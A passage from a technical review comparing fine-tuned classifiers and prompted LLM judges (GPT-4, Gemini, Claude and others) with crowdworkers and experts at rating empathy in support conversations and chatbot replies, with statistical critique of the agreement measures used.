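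GPT-4 trails the best classifier by 31.6 points of macro-F1 on EMH, but by only 8.0 on ESConv. The ESConv gap is almost entirely in precision. GPT-4's recall, averaged over "yes" and "no" answers, is 74.3, compared with 74.8 for Flan-T5-Large and 73.5 for Flan-T5-XL. Its precision is 66.4, compared with 76.8 and 78.6. GPT-4 therefore distinguished the strategies about as well as the classifiers did, but it answered "yes" too often.

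Some of those extra yeses may have been reasonable. Each supporter utterance in ESConv has one label from a set of seven strategies, and Xu and Jiang turned that choice into seven separate yes/no questions. If a supporter offers reassurance and asks a question in the same utterance, the reference contains only one of the two labels, so a judge that recognises both is marked wrong on one. The ESConv prompts also gave no definitions and asked only, in a single sentence, whether "the therapist" was, for example, providing suggestions. The EMH prompts did include definitions, yet GPT-4 did much worse there, with a macro-recall of 51.5 against 76.6 for Flan-T5-XL.

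Adding one worked example per label to the prompt left GPT-4's macro-F1 on EMH almost unchanged and lowered its score on ESConv by six points. Xu and Jiang suggest that the longer prompts may have been harder to process, but they didn't test this.

The open models show how much a prompted result depends on the model. Flan-UL2 almost never answered "no" on EMH, and its macro-F1 was 13.6. Flan-T5-XXL gave more sensible answers, but on ESConv it labelled about half of all utterances as reflection of feelings, when the true share was 8%. Flan-T5-XXL also allows a cleaner comparison of prompting with fine-tuning than GPT-4 does, because Flan-T5-XL is a smaller model from the same family, already trained on similar instructions. After fine-tuning on EMH, Flan-T5-XL scored 34 points higher than the prompted Flan-T5-XXL. Model size can't explain that difference, so the labelled examples must account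 for most of it.

### Where the classifiers fail

Flan-T5-XL averaged 77.0 on EMH, with 82.5 for emotional reactions, 82.3 for explorations and only 66.2 for interpretations. The interpretations score is low because of the middle level, weak interpretations such as "I understand how you feel". The corpus has just 114 of these, and Flan-T5-XL's F1 on them was 0.22 out of 1. All three of the earlier classifiers scored zero. The correct interpretation score for the reply to the anxious poster is 1, so even the best classifiers would probably have got it wrong.

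Small differences between the classifiers also deserve little weight. Xu and Jiang say that they averaged results over the five splits, but the detailed EMH figures look like the results of a single split. Every model's recall is a multiple of 1/19 for weak interpretations, 1/28 for weak explorations and 1/32 for strong emotional reactions, as it would be if one test set contained 19, 28 and 32 of these replies. The headline scores are averages of the detailed figures. If they do come from one test set of about 600 replies, the one-point lead of Flan-T5-XL over RoBERTa-Large could easily be chance, but the gap of more than 30 points between GPT-4 and the classifiers is too large to be.

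### What made the best classifiers work

Xu and Jiang ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. They used Empeval and, except when varying model size, Flan-T5-Large. The scores below are macro-F1.

| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding written instructions | 72.4 | 78.0 |
| Adding the three following utterances | 75.6 | 78.0 |
| Replacing cross-entropy with LDAM loss | 77.2 | 77.5 |
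| Replacing cross-entropy with focal loss | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Increasing size from 60 to 220 million parameters | 66.4 | 75.7 |
| Increasing size from 220 to 770 million | 75.7 | 78.0 |
| Increasing size from 770 million to 3 billion | 78.0 | 77.5 |

Apart from the first increase in size, the instructions made the largest difference. Without them, Flan-T5-Large would have scored below plain BERT-Large, which reached 75.9 on this corpus. Its lead over the encoders therefore depends on the written task description, not just on its being a newer model. The prompt gives a rough definition of the label, and training on labelled examples adjusts the cutoff for applying it.

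Increasing model size beyond 770 million parameters didn't improve performance. Xu and Jiang suspect that the 3-billion-parameter model overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training set that didn't carry over to the test set. That is plausible for a corpus of 1,833 items, although the half-point difference is too small to need much explanation.

Including the utterances after the one being labelled added 2.4 points, but a live monitor can't use them. These later utterances may matter more for perceived empathy than for intents, but we can't tell from the published ablation, which averages all 20 labels.

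### What the experiment leaves open

Xu and Jiang tested GPT-4-0613, which was already more than a year old when they published in November 2024. They say that they should ideally have included GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so 45.4 is a poor guide to what an LLM judge would score on EMH today. The result does show that a model that can write fluent supportive replies, as GPT-4 could, may still apply an annotation scheme badly.

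All three corpora contain conversations between people. Chatbot responses are usually longer, more polished and more uniformly supportive, and Xu and Jiang warn that their findings may not apply to conversations with chatbots.

The most serious omission is perceived empathy. Only Empeval has labels for it, and a privacy restriction prevented GPT-4 from being tested on that corpus. The evidence against GPT-4 therefore comes entirely from labels for what the supporter said, which depend on fine distinctions in an annotation manual. Judging whether a customer would feel understood is a different task, and a general model might be better or worse at it.

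The classifiers were trained on roughly 2,500 EMH replies, scored by the same small group of annotators who scored the test replies. GPT-4 received a paragraph of definitions and at most three examples, so it had little chance to pick up the annotators' unwritten habits. The comparison is fair for a team that has such labels and wants more of the same, but less fair as a test of which method judges empathy better. This is one reason other researchers have had experts relabel some of the replies.

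### The WASSA competitions

From 2021 to 2024, the Workshop on Computational Approaches to Subjectivity, Sentiment & Social Media Analysis (WASSA) ran competitions on predicting empathy. The early rounds used essays that people had written after reading upsetting news articles, and later rounds added conversations. *Findings of WASSA 2024 Shared Task on Empathy and Personality Detection* (Giorgi, Sedoc and colleagues, 2024) describes data at the level of the person, the essay, the dialogue and the single turn, with outside annotators labelling empathy and emotion. According to the call for participation from the Association for Computational Linguistics, participants in one track predicted the perceived empathy of a whole dialogue, while those in another predicted perceived empathy turn by turn, along with the polarity and intensity of the emotion.

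Fine-tuning dominated these competitions, usually with RoBERTa. *ConText at WASSA 2024 Empathy and Personality Shared Task* (2024) describes the winner of the 2024 turn-level track, which fed each utterance to the language model together with the earlier utterances relevant to the task. The more common approach was to encode each utterance separately and then combine the results. The same team came a close second in predicting how empathic one participant found the other. Its success fits Xu and Jiang's finding that context helps.

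*Turn-Level Empathy Prediction Using Psychological Indicators* (2024), another entry, combined the two methods. GPT-4o rated each turn on six indicators, including perspective-taking, compassion and extroversion, and wrote a sentence explaining each rating. The team then added the ratings and explanations to the text and used it to fine-tune DeBERTa, an encoder similar to RoBERTa. Adding the indicators raised the correlation with human labels. GPT-4o didn't have to match the annotators' scale, because DeBERTa learned how GPT-4o's ratings related to the human labels.

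*EMPATH* (Rao, Liang and Jiang, 2026) uses a broader mixture of fine-tuned models, prompted models, older dialogue metrics and a new measure of whether a reply's emotional tone suits what the other person said. This measure ranks a cheerful reply to good news above a flat one, for example. The system first adds the components that correlate least with one another, which should keep their mistakes from overlapping. It needs no labels to choose this order.

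EMPATH produced the best results so far on the competition data. On a separate dataset, EmpatheticExchanges, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.486, compared with 0.407 for the 2024 winner. Even so, EMPATH's scores account for only about 24% of the variation in the human scores. Neither system is accurate enough to score single turns when each score has to be reliable.

### Essays labelled by their writers

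*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (Hasan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses NewsEmp, the data from the WASSA competitions, which consists of essays rather than dialogue. After reading about harm to people or nature, each participant wrote an essay and rated how sympathetic, moved, compassionate, tender, warm and soft-hearted they felt, from 1 to 7. The average of the six ratings is the empathy score that a model has to predict from the essay.

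The team used prompted models to improve a classifier's training data in two ways. The first replaced a writer's score with the score from Llama 3 or GPT-4o whenever the two scores differed by more than a set threshold, usually around 4 points. The second used the prompted model to label extra essays. Neither changed the test labels. The table gives Pearson correlations with the writers' own scores on the 83 test essays of the 2024 dataset.

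| Method | Median of five runs | Best of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 2024 essays with writers' labels | 0.331 | 0.378 |
| The same, plus 2022 essays with writers' labels | 0.485 | 0.594 |
| The same, but with Llama's labels for the 2022 essays | 0.513 | 0.571 |
| RoBERTa, 2024 and 2022 essays, corrected at a threshold of 4 | 0.589 | 0.627 |
| RoBERTa, three datasets, corrected at a threshold of 4.5 | 0.548 | 0.648 |
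| Llama 3, zero-shot | 0.441 | |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.581 | |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.648 beat the previous record of 0.629, but it came from the best of five training runs and the most favourable of three thresholds. The median run with that set-up scored 0.548, below GPT-4o without fine-tuning. The best median in the table, 0.589, is practically the same as GPT-4o's score. With only 83 essays, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4o's correlation runs from about 0.42 to 0.71, too wide to tell which is better. Reporting the best run was normal in this competition, and Hasan and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the medians as well.

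The prompt also affected Llama's correlation, which was 0.441 when Llama had to rate the six feelings separately, as the writers had done, and 0.405 when it had to give one overall empathy score.

Hasan and colleagues argue that many of the writers' self-reported empathy scores are wrong. One person wrote that "my heart just breaks for the people that are affected by this" and reported an empathy of 1.0, while Llama gave the essay 6.4. Another summarised a mining disaster without any visible feeling and reported 7.0, while Llama gave it 1.83. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 between Llama and GPT-4o, but 0.27 between Llama and the writers. For the 20 essays with the largest disagreements, three co-authors chose between the two scores without knowing which was which. A majority preferred the model's score for 18 of the 20.

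Careless answers probably explain some of these cases. Training on the corrected labels improved the prediction of uncorrected ones, which would be hard to explain if the corrections had only removed good information. The rest of the argument is weaker. The co-authors judged the empathy expressed in the essay, whereas the writers had reported what they felt, and someone can be deeply moved yet write a dry summary. The two models' agreement isn't independent confirmation either, since both can read only the essay and may share the same biases. Llama's agreement with the writers also varied widely between groups, and their concordance (a correlation that also penalises differences in level) was negative for the 117 essays by Hispanic or Latino writers. The data can't show whether the disagreements come from noisy labels or from bias in the model.

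Hasan and colleagues also found that the competition's datasets overlap, which affects comparisons of scores across years. Of the 100 test essays in the 2023 dataset, 44 also appear in the 2024 validation set. A model trained on the 2024 data scored 0.576 on the 2023 test, above the published record of 0.563, because its training data included many of the answers.

### Encoders and prompted judges on new text

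Most of the classifiers in the comparisons so far were trained and tested on the same kind of text, labelled in the same way. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers without that advantage. The paper studied whether training chatbots to be warmer makes them less accurate, which required measuring empathy in the chatbots' replies.

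The fine-tuned model was DeBERTa-v3-large, trained on about 45,000 texts from several sources. The largest source was a version of EmpatheticDialogues with empathy scores from 1 to 5, followed by WASSA conversations and essays, then conversations between people and chatbots. All scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Combining the sources gave far more training data than any single corpus offers, but it also put labels that measure different things on one scale. A WASSA essay label is the writer's report of their own feelings, while a conversation label is an annotator's view of someone else's turn.

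They trained four versions. The first sorted texts into five bins, and the second, a regression model, predicted the score directly. The third added a penalty for ranking a less empathic rewrite of a reply above a more empathic one, and the fourth also compressed the range of the training scores. On held-out data, mostly from the same sources as the training data, the first two reached a correlation of 0.82 with the human labels.

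For the main test, the team had GPT-4o write an empathetic and a non-empathetic answer to each question, similar in content and length, and had GPT-4o-mini write a short neutral one. In one example, a user has packed all their kitchen utensils and has no fork for a takeaway. Both GPT-4o answers suggest chopsticks or asking a neighbour. The empathetic one also acknowledges how frustrating the situation is and ends by telling the user not to be too hard on themselves, while the non-empathetic one says these things happen to everyone.

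Three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the median ratings determined which answer in a pair was more empathic. The percentages below show how often each judge put the pair in the same order.

| Judge | Similar length and content | Empathetic against short neutral | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 57.2% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 59.7% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
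| DeBERTa, five bins | 60.7% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| DeBERTa, regression | 58.3% | 97.0% | 77.7% |
| DeBERTa, regression with ranking penalty | 58.3% | 97.7% | 78.0% |
| DeBERTa, ranking penalty and compressed scores | 55.0% | 85.3% | 70.2% |
| Older warmth score | 50.7% | 11.7% | 31.2% |

Fine-tuned and prompted judges did about equally well, apart from the version with compressed scores. Both kinds were far better than the older warmth score, which compares word probabilities from GPT-2 and seems to favour short texts. Nearly every method worked on the easy pairs, but no judge agreed with people much more than 60% of the time on the difficult ones.

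Shi and colleagues conclude that prompted judges are less reliable on subtle differences, and suggest that a classifier trained specifically on empathy learns a more precise boundary. Their results offer little support for this. The percentages imply 300 difficult pairs, so the five-bin classifier's lead over Gemini is only three pairs, and each figure has a margin of error of between five and six points. The scoring may also slightly favour the encoders, because the team counted near-ties as disagreements, and a prompted judge that returns whole numbers from 1 to 5 will tie more often than an encoder that returns a decimal.

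The human labels limit the scores too. No participant rated two answers to the same question, so different people rated the two answers in each pair. If a strict rater judged the more empathetic answer and a generous one judged the other, the less empathetic answer could get the higher rating. Taking the median of three to five ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A perfect judge would therefore score below 100% on the difficult pairs, although it is unclear how far below.

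The judges agreed more closely on how whole models ranked. Shi and colleagues used the two prompted judges and four encoders to score three chatbots, each in an original, a warmth-trained and an adaptive version. The warmth-trained version ranked first in 17 of 18 comparisons. The scores themselves could still differ widely. For the original Llama model's answers to factual questions, GPT-4o gave an average of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the five-bin classifier gave 0.84. If the minimum acceptable average were 0.5, the model would fail with GPT-4o as the judge and pass with the classifier.

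### Wider tests of text classification

Research on other kinds of text fits the same pattern. Bucher and Martini found in 2024 that small fine-tuned models beat zero-shot prompting in tests that included emotion. Pecher and colleagues showed that the number of labels needed to beat prompting varies widely with the task. EMH has plenty of examples of its common labels but too few of its rare ones, which matches where the classifiers succeeded and failed.

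Šuppa and Kopčan's results make the choice between the methods look less stark. They used 13 tasks on which prompting had done worse, so their results can't show how often it does worse. But with 500 labels, automatically rewritten questions closed more of the gap than a fine-tuned encoder did, and a large open model fine-tuned with LoRA closed nearly all of it.

Xu and Jiang gave GPT-4 hand-written prompts with at most three examples, which left nearly all of the labelled data unused. Flan-T5-XL would face much stronger competition from a current model with a prompt revised against a few hundred EMH labels, or from a current open model fine-tuned on the same replies. The fine-tuned model could also keep the written definitions that helped Flan-T5 so much.

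## Language models compared with trained experts and crowdworkers

Xu and Jiang counted every disagreement with the human labels as the judge's mistake, but each EMH label came from a single crowdworker, so some of the mistakes may have been in the labels. In a 2026 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts relabel conversations that crowdworkers had already scored, and compared language models with both groups. The best model agreed with the experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, and much more closely than the crowdworkers did. However, the comparison favoured the model in several ways, and experts in some other studies have agreed with one another far less.

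### Who rated what

The 200 conversations included 50 from each of the four schemes described earlier, and the supporter was always a person. From EmpatheticDialogues, the team used only conversations about negative emotions, such as fear or guilt. For each of the three older datasets, they picked 10 conversations from the top quarter of crowd scores, 10 from the bottom quarter and 30 from the middle. They chose the Lend an Ear conversations at random.

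The four schemes contain 21 questions, so each expert gave 1,050 ratings. The experts received a brief overview of each scheme and the same questions and criteria as the crowdworkers.

The models received much more guidance. Their prompt opened with a long guide to empathic communication, which showed weak replies next to better ones and gave advice such as "Validate First, Solve Later". The prompt then gave three example conversations with the experts' scores, followed by the conversation to judge, the question and the rating scale. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three are now well behind current models.

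### Where the raters agreed

The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The preprint's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but the 21 values in its results have a median of 0.33.) Gemini came closer to the experts' median rating than the crowd did on 18 of the 21 questions. The table shows ten of the questions.

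| Question | Pairs of experts (median) | Gemini and experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues: empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| EPITOME: emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| EPITOME: interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| EPITOME: explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Perceived Empathy: understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Perceived Empathy: effort | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
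| Lend an Ear: encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Lend an Ear: unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Lend an Ear: paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Lend an Ear: dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Kumar and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of each behavior is visible in the transcript. Raters mostly agree about questions and advice because they can see them in the text. Dismissal is harder to identify because the same words can be a brush-off or clumsy sympathy, so raters have to guess what the supporter meant and how the other person took it. The experts still reached moderate agreement on dismissal, while Gemini barely beat chance. GPT-4o and Claude did no better, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.14. This is a serious weakness in a judge meant to catch harmful replies.

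The explanation doesn't fit every row. The experts' agreement on paraphrasing was only 0.43, even though paraphrasing is visible in the text. They agreed more (0.66) on how much effort a supporter made, which nobody can see, perhaps because they all took longer replies as a sign of effort. Kappa also depends on how much the 50 conversations varied, so some differences between rows may have little to do with the wording of the questions.

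In the EPITOME rows, Gemini's kappa on explorations was 0.76 with the experts but only 0.31 with the public crowd labels. It would have seemed bad at recognising explorations if it had been tested only against the public labels. GPT-4's low scores in the earlier comparison on EMH may therefore be partly due to the labels, although the crowd labels for emotional reactions matched the experts' well.

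The labels limit the fine-tuned classifiers too. Kumar and colleagues didn't test any, but a classifier that reproduced these crowd labels perfectly would have a kappa of only 0.51 with the experts on explorations and 0.37 on interpretations. A real classifier might do somewhat better, because training on thousands of replies can average out an annotator's occasional mistakes, though not the habits that annotators share.

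All these values are imprecise. With 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.39 to 0.75, and weighted kappa is roughly as uncertain. Chance could easily explain the gap between Gemini and the crowd on emotional reactions, but it is less likely to explain the gap on explorations.

### One reply, two readings

In one of the paper's EPITOME examples, a Reddit user writes about being alone. The reply includes "Being alone is difficult" and "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?", and the responder mentions having reconnected with an old friend.

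All three experts scored the question as a weak exploration. They found it superficial and thought it pushed the work of support back onto the user and the people around them. The crowdworker scored it as strong. The experts also scored the reply as a weak interpretation, because "Being alone is difficult" restates the user's situation and feeling. The crowdworker again chose strong, citing the line about the old friend. Gemini's scores were close to the experts'.

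Kumar and colleagues say the crowdworker missed the nuances here, because the line about the friend doesn't directly communicate an understanding of feelings. But under the EPITOME guidelines, describing a similar experience counts as a strong interpretation. The crowdworker had been trained on those guidelines and may have been applying them correctly.

Gemini also had help with this example from the guide in its prompt, which describes a supporter asking a lonely person, "Is there anyone else you can talk to about this?", and warns that the question may push the person away. The experts objected to the Reddit reply for almost the same reason. The crowdworkers did not have this guide. Gemini's agreement with the experts therefore shows that a model can apply a view that experts have written down for it, which is what most users of an LLM judge want. It is weaker evidence that the model would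 have reached the same view without the guide.

### Crowdworkers' higher ratings

Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In the EPITOME sample, crowdworkers found strong interpretations in 50% of conversations, compared with 20% for the experts. Gemini's ratings usually fell between those of the two groups.

Some disagreements were about the basic meaning of a reply. One Lend an Ear supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the other person's bad experience as something that happens to everyone. One crowdworker agreed, but another said it validated emotions, a third said it encouraged elaboration, and a fourth said it demonstrated understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in the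 same response. No two experts disagreed in that way. The comparison is a little unfair to the crowdworkers, because some conversations had as many as 11 crowd raters, and a larger group is more likely to contain one unusual reading.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers either reward good intentions or put in less effort. The study's results don't show which explanation is right. Training alone doesn't seem to bring annotators into agreement with experts, since EPITOME's trained annotators still disagreed with the experts about explorations. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't eliminate the difference from the experts' ratings either, as expected if crowdworkers are lenient in the same way.

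Crowdworkers may be able to tell good support from bad even if their ratings are high. A crowd that ranked every conversation as the experts did, but scored each one a point higher, would get a low weighted kappa, like the shifted judge in the earlier example. Kumar and colleagues found in their later study of people practising with a language model that participants reliably recognised responses that met the normative criteria as more empathic. Crowdworkers may therefore be better at comparing replies than at placing them on a scale. Their ratings were also closer than the experts' to those of the people who had received the support.

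### The case against F1

Many researchers treat the experts' median rating as the truth and report a judge's F1 score against it. Kumar and colleagues argue that F1 is misleading on subjective scales. Measured by weighted kappa, the experts were more reliable on Perceived Empathy than on EPITOME. Their F1 scores nevertheless averaged 32.0 out of 100 on Perceived Empathy and 63.9 on EPITOME, because the Perceived Empathy scale has seven points instead of three.

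Splitting the scale in two avoids that problem, but the result depends on the split. On the question mentioned earlier, where F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, the average over the possible splits was 68.4, while the F1 over all seven points was only 16.4. With the most favourable split, all nine Perceived Empathy questions reached an F1 of 100. That score is easy to reach when the split is near the end of the scale. If no rater gives a 1, splitting the scale into "1" and "2 to 7" puts every reply in the same category, and any two raters agree perfectly.

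The argument for replacing F1 with kappa is convincing for graded ratings, where a small error is better than a large one. It is weaker when a team has to find every reply of one kind, such as dismissive replies, because the team needs to know the precision and recall for that label. Kappa also has problems when a label is rare, so teams that use it still need to look at the individual labels.

### How near is near-expert?

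In *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), Northwestern University told the public that models judge empathy "almost as well as human experts". This claim rests mainly on agreement scores of 0.60 for Gemini and 0.58 for the experts, which aren't directly comparable. The team compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings, but compared each expert with one other expert at a time. A median is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with.

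A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared judgement plus an independent, normally distributed error, and two experts correlate at $\rho$. The median of three such errors has about 45% of the variance of one. A fourth expert, just as good as the others, would then correlate with the median at

$$r = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + 0.45(1-\rho)}}$$

If we treat weighted kappa as a correlation and set $\rho = 0.58$, the fourth expert would score 0.66. Gemini's score of 0.60 is lower, and would correspond to an agreement of about 0.53 with a single expert, compared with 0.58 among the experts.

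The paper's supplement has another table of agreement between models and experts, and the medians over its 21 questions are lower than the headline figure.

| Model | Prompt with scored examples | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The paper doesn't explain why Gemini has a median of 0.53 here and 0.60 in the main results. The supplement may show the median of three separate comparisons, one with each expert, which would fit the calculation above. The choice of model and prompt moved the median by up to 0.17. Asking for reasoning helped two of the models and hurt the third.

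*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* measured the same effect directly in a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. With GPT-4o counted as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone. GPT-4o still did well by this stricter measure, so the choice of reference doesn't explain the models' good results.

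The experts' agreement could also have been higher. Communication researchers normally write a detailed coding manual and train coders until they agree. Kumar and colleagues skipped this step so that experts and crowdworkers would face the same task, and they call their expert agreement a conservative lower bound. Their experts' median Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, while trained coders in research they cite on a related scheme reached 0.73 on 15-minute conversations. Gemini was slightly less reliable than experts who had received only a short briefing, and it is unknown how it would compare with fully trained coders.

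### Coders of counselling and therapy sessions

Other teams have compared models with people who code counselling sessions, often using schemes from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and two certified practitioners code 72 messages from two Spanish-language practice sessions in which a chatbot played the adolescent. They compared GPT-4.1 with each practitioner separately, so its agreement with each practitioner can be compared directly with the practitioners' agreement with each other.

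| Technique | Two practitioners | GPT-4.1 and each practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0 and 0 |

The values are Cohen's kappas. The pattern resembles the one for Gemini. GPT-4.1 agreed closely with the practitioners on visible acts but failed on complex reflections, which require inference because they put into words a meaning or feeling that the client has only implied. GPT-4.1 identified none, while the practitioners identified four and three. With so few examples the zeros are weak evidence, but they show how a judge can miss every instance of a skill and still match a human coder on about 95% of messages. Cardozo and colleagues note that neural networks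 trained on labelled sessions in 2016 had kappas of 0.30 to 0.50 for reflections, so reflections were difficult for fine-tuned models too.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) applied the EPITOME scheme to a harder test, transcripts of real psychotherapy. For each component, GPT-4o-mini and three trained university students, not clinicians, scored 50 therapist utterances.

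| Component | ICC among students | ICC between GPT-4o-mini and students |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Interpretations | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Explorations | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The team then ran the same prompts on five newer models. Their average ICCs for the three components ranged from 0.77 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) to 0.84 (Claude Sonnet 4.6), all higher than the 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini and the 0.74 among the students.

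These figures look much better than those from Kumar and colleagues, partly because of the statistic. Chen and colleagues report the reliability of an average over several raters. It is related to the reliability of one rater by

$$ICC_k = \frac{k \times ICC_1}{1 + (k-1)\,ICC_1}$$

An ICC of 0.63 for emotional reactions with three students corresponds to only 0.37 for one student. The single-student values for interpretations and explorations are 0.52 and 0.61. The team also chose its samples to balance the labels, which usually raises agreement, whereas most utterances in a real session would probably score 0.

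The same team tested its prompt on EMH and got an average correlation of 0.70 with the crowd labels. A high correlation is easier to get than a high macro-F1, so this result isn't necessarily far better than GPT-4's macro-F1 of 45 on the same corpus. The team had also used EMH to refine the prompt.

Broader judgements about a relationship seem to be harder for models than EPITOME's components. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a study by Li and colleagues of 859 text-based sessions between 9 counsellors and 82 clients. The models rated the working alliance, which covers agreement on goals, cooperation on tasks and the bond between counsellor and client. GPT-4 with detailed guidelines and chain-of-thought did best, and its ratings correlated at about 0.50 with those of human experts. The guidelines raised the models' correlations by 24% on average, and GPT-4's by 76% on whether the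 counsellor and client liked each other. This fits the view that much of Gemini's success came from what the experts had written into its prompt.

### When experts disagree

Expert agreement is a useful benchmark for a judge only if the experts agree reasonably well, and in some studies they don't. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) had 15 counselling experts rate 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, with AI playing both counsellor and client. On four of the five scales, including empathy, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26. By the formula above, averaging the ratings of three experts would raise this to 0.43 to 0.51, and averaging those of nine, about the number who rated each session, would raise it to 0.69 to 0.76. The experts had no joint training for the task, which probably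 lowered their agreement.

Training experts together may not make their ratings agree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) gave three certified psychiatrists a detailed rubric and a 90-minute session of practice and discussion before they rated 360 chatbot replies. For empathy, the ICC for a single rater was 0.20 and Krippendorff's alpha was −0.02. The most generous psychiatrist rated empathy 1.24 points higher on average than the strictest, on a five-point scale.

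In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their standards. One looked first for possible harm, another asked whether the reply would keep the person engaged and lead them to seek help, and the third looked for attention to the person's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of their scores does not represent the clinical judgement of any of them.

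The psychiatrists probably agreed less than the three experts in Kumar and colleagues for several reasons. Those experts all studied communication, and one had trained with another, whereas the psychiatrists were deliberately chosen from different backgrounds. The experts also rated human replies that ranged from dismissive to skilful. The psychiatrists rated replies from four chatbots, which probably varied less in quality and so gave them fewer clear differences to agree on.

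If experts agree as little as the psychiatrists did, a judge could match their level of agreement and still be useless. A judge can also agree more with one expert than with another. In the study by Cardozo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and the two practitioners completed a checklist of the steps each session should include. The practitioners' kappa with each other was 0.53, while GPT-4.1's was 0.67 with one of them and 0.26 with the other. If the study had used only one practitioner as the reference, GPT-4.1 would have looked either better than a human coder or unreliable, depending on which practitioner it was.

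## Ratings of chatbot replies: rankings and score levels

People wrote all the supportive messages in the comparison with communication experts, but most evaluations now score chatbots. Chatbot replies are harder to tell apart because nearly all are polite and fairly supportive. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, human raters gave three models' replies to 101 Reddit posts average empathy scores between 4.14 and 4.20, compared with 3.71 for replies by people with a background in psychology.

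LLM judges usually rank chatbots in roughly the same order as people do. They tend to give good chatbots higher scores than people do, and they are much less accurate on single replies than on averages.

### Four judges and three psychiatric experts

The largest test is MentalAlign-70k, by Badawi and colleagues. It contains 1,000 messages from three counselling datasets, each with ten replies. Nine came from language models, ranging from GPT-4o to the small open model Qwen3-4B. The tenth was the human-written reply from the original dataset, though ChatGPT had rephrased some of these replies.

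Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies without knowing who had written them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini rated the same replies. The experts and the models used the same rubric, which scores seven attributes from 1 to 5. For empathy, a 4 means "Good empathy, warm but could be deeper", and a 5 means the reply fully acknowledges and validates the person's feelings.

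The table compares each judge's empathy scores with the experts'. The team calculated the two ICCs from average scores for nine sources of replies, after leaving out replies from the judge's own model family.

| Judge | Consistency (95% interval) | Absolute agreement | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 (0.43 to 0.96) | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| o4-mini | 0.88 (0.48 to 0.95) | 0.50 | 0.58 |
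| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 (0.40 to 0.92) | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 (0.33 to 0.89) | 0.29 | 0.82 |

The gap between the two ICCs comes from score inflation. For Claude, the mean squares are 0.423 for differences between sources, 1.846 for the difference in level between Claude and the experts, and 0.021 for the remainder. Consistency is therefore

$$\frac{0.423 - 0.021}{0.423 + 0.021} = 0.91$$

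and absolute agreement is

$$\frac{0.423 - 0.021}{0.423 + 0.021 + \frac{2}{9}(1.846 - 0.021)} = 0.47$$

The high consistency figures depend heavily on one easy comparison, between the human replies and the chatbots' replies. The published averages imply that the experts gave the human replies only about 2.8 for empathy, while the chatbots averaged between 3.62 and 4.60. The human replies alone account for about two-thirds of the variation in the experts' average scores, so a judge can get much of the way to a high ICC just by rating them as the least empathic.

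This probably also explains the wide confidence intervals. When the team resampled the nine sources, about 35% of the draws would have left out the human replies, leaving the judge to distinguish between chatbots that the experts rated much more similarly.

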